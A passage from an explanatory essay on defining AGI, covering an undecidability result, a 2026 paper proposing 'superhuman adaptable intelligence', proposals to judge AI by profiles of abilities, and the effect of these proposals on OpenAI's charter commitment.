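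His other main result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Similar proofs apply to almost any interesting claim about what programs do. People can still gather good evidence about a particular system, just as a driving test is useful even though it cannot prove that a candidate will never crash.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the term "artificial general intelligence". They deny that human intelligence is general, and give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the greatest human chess player, who is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. People seem general to themselves, they argue, because they do not notice the countless tasks they cannot do. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected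 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of either.

They instead define it as an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This is an improvement on tests of fixed skills, which go out of date as models train on them. But "important" is no clearer than "economically valuable", and they do not say how quickly the AI must learn to qualify. Their criticism of other definitions is also careless in places. Their table of faults lists OpenAI's wording twice, once attributed to Morris and colleagues, and finds a different fault with it each time.

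Other proposals drop the single threshold. *Beyond the Turing test*, from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* proposing that an AI be judged by whether its strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, rather than by how close it is to human level. Nguyen imagines a language with a separate word for each aspect of intelligence, so that people could say a system had one but lacked another. The profile of ten abilities already does part of this, and it is more useful than the total to someone deciding whether to trust a system with a job.

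Giving up the threshold creates a problem for promises that depend on it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. If AGI is measured as a profile of ten abilities, someone must still decide which profile is enough before anyone can tell when that promise applies.
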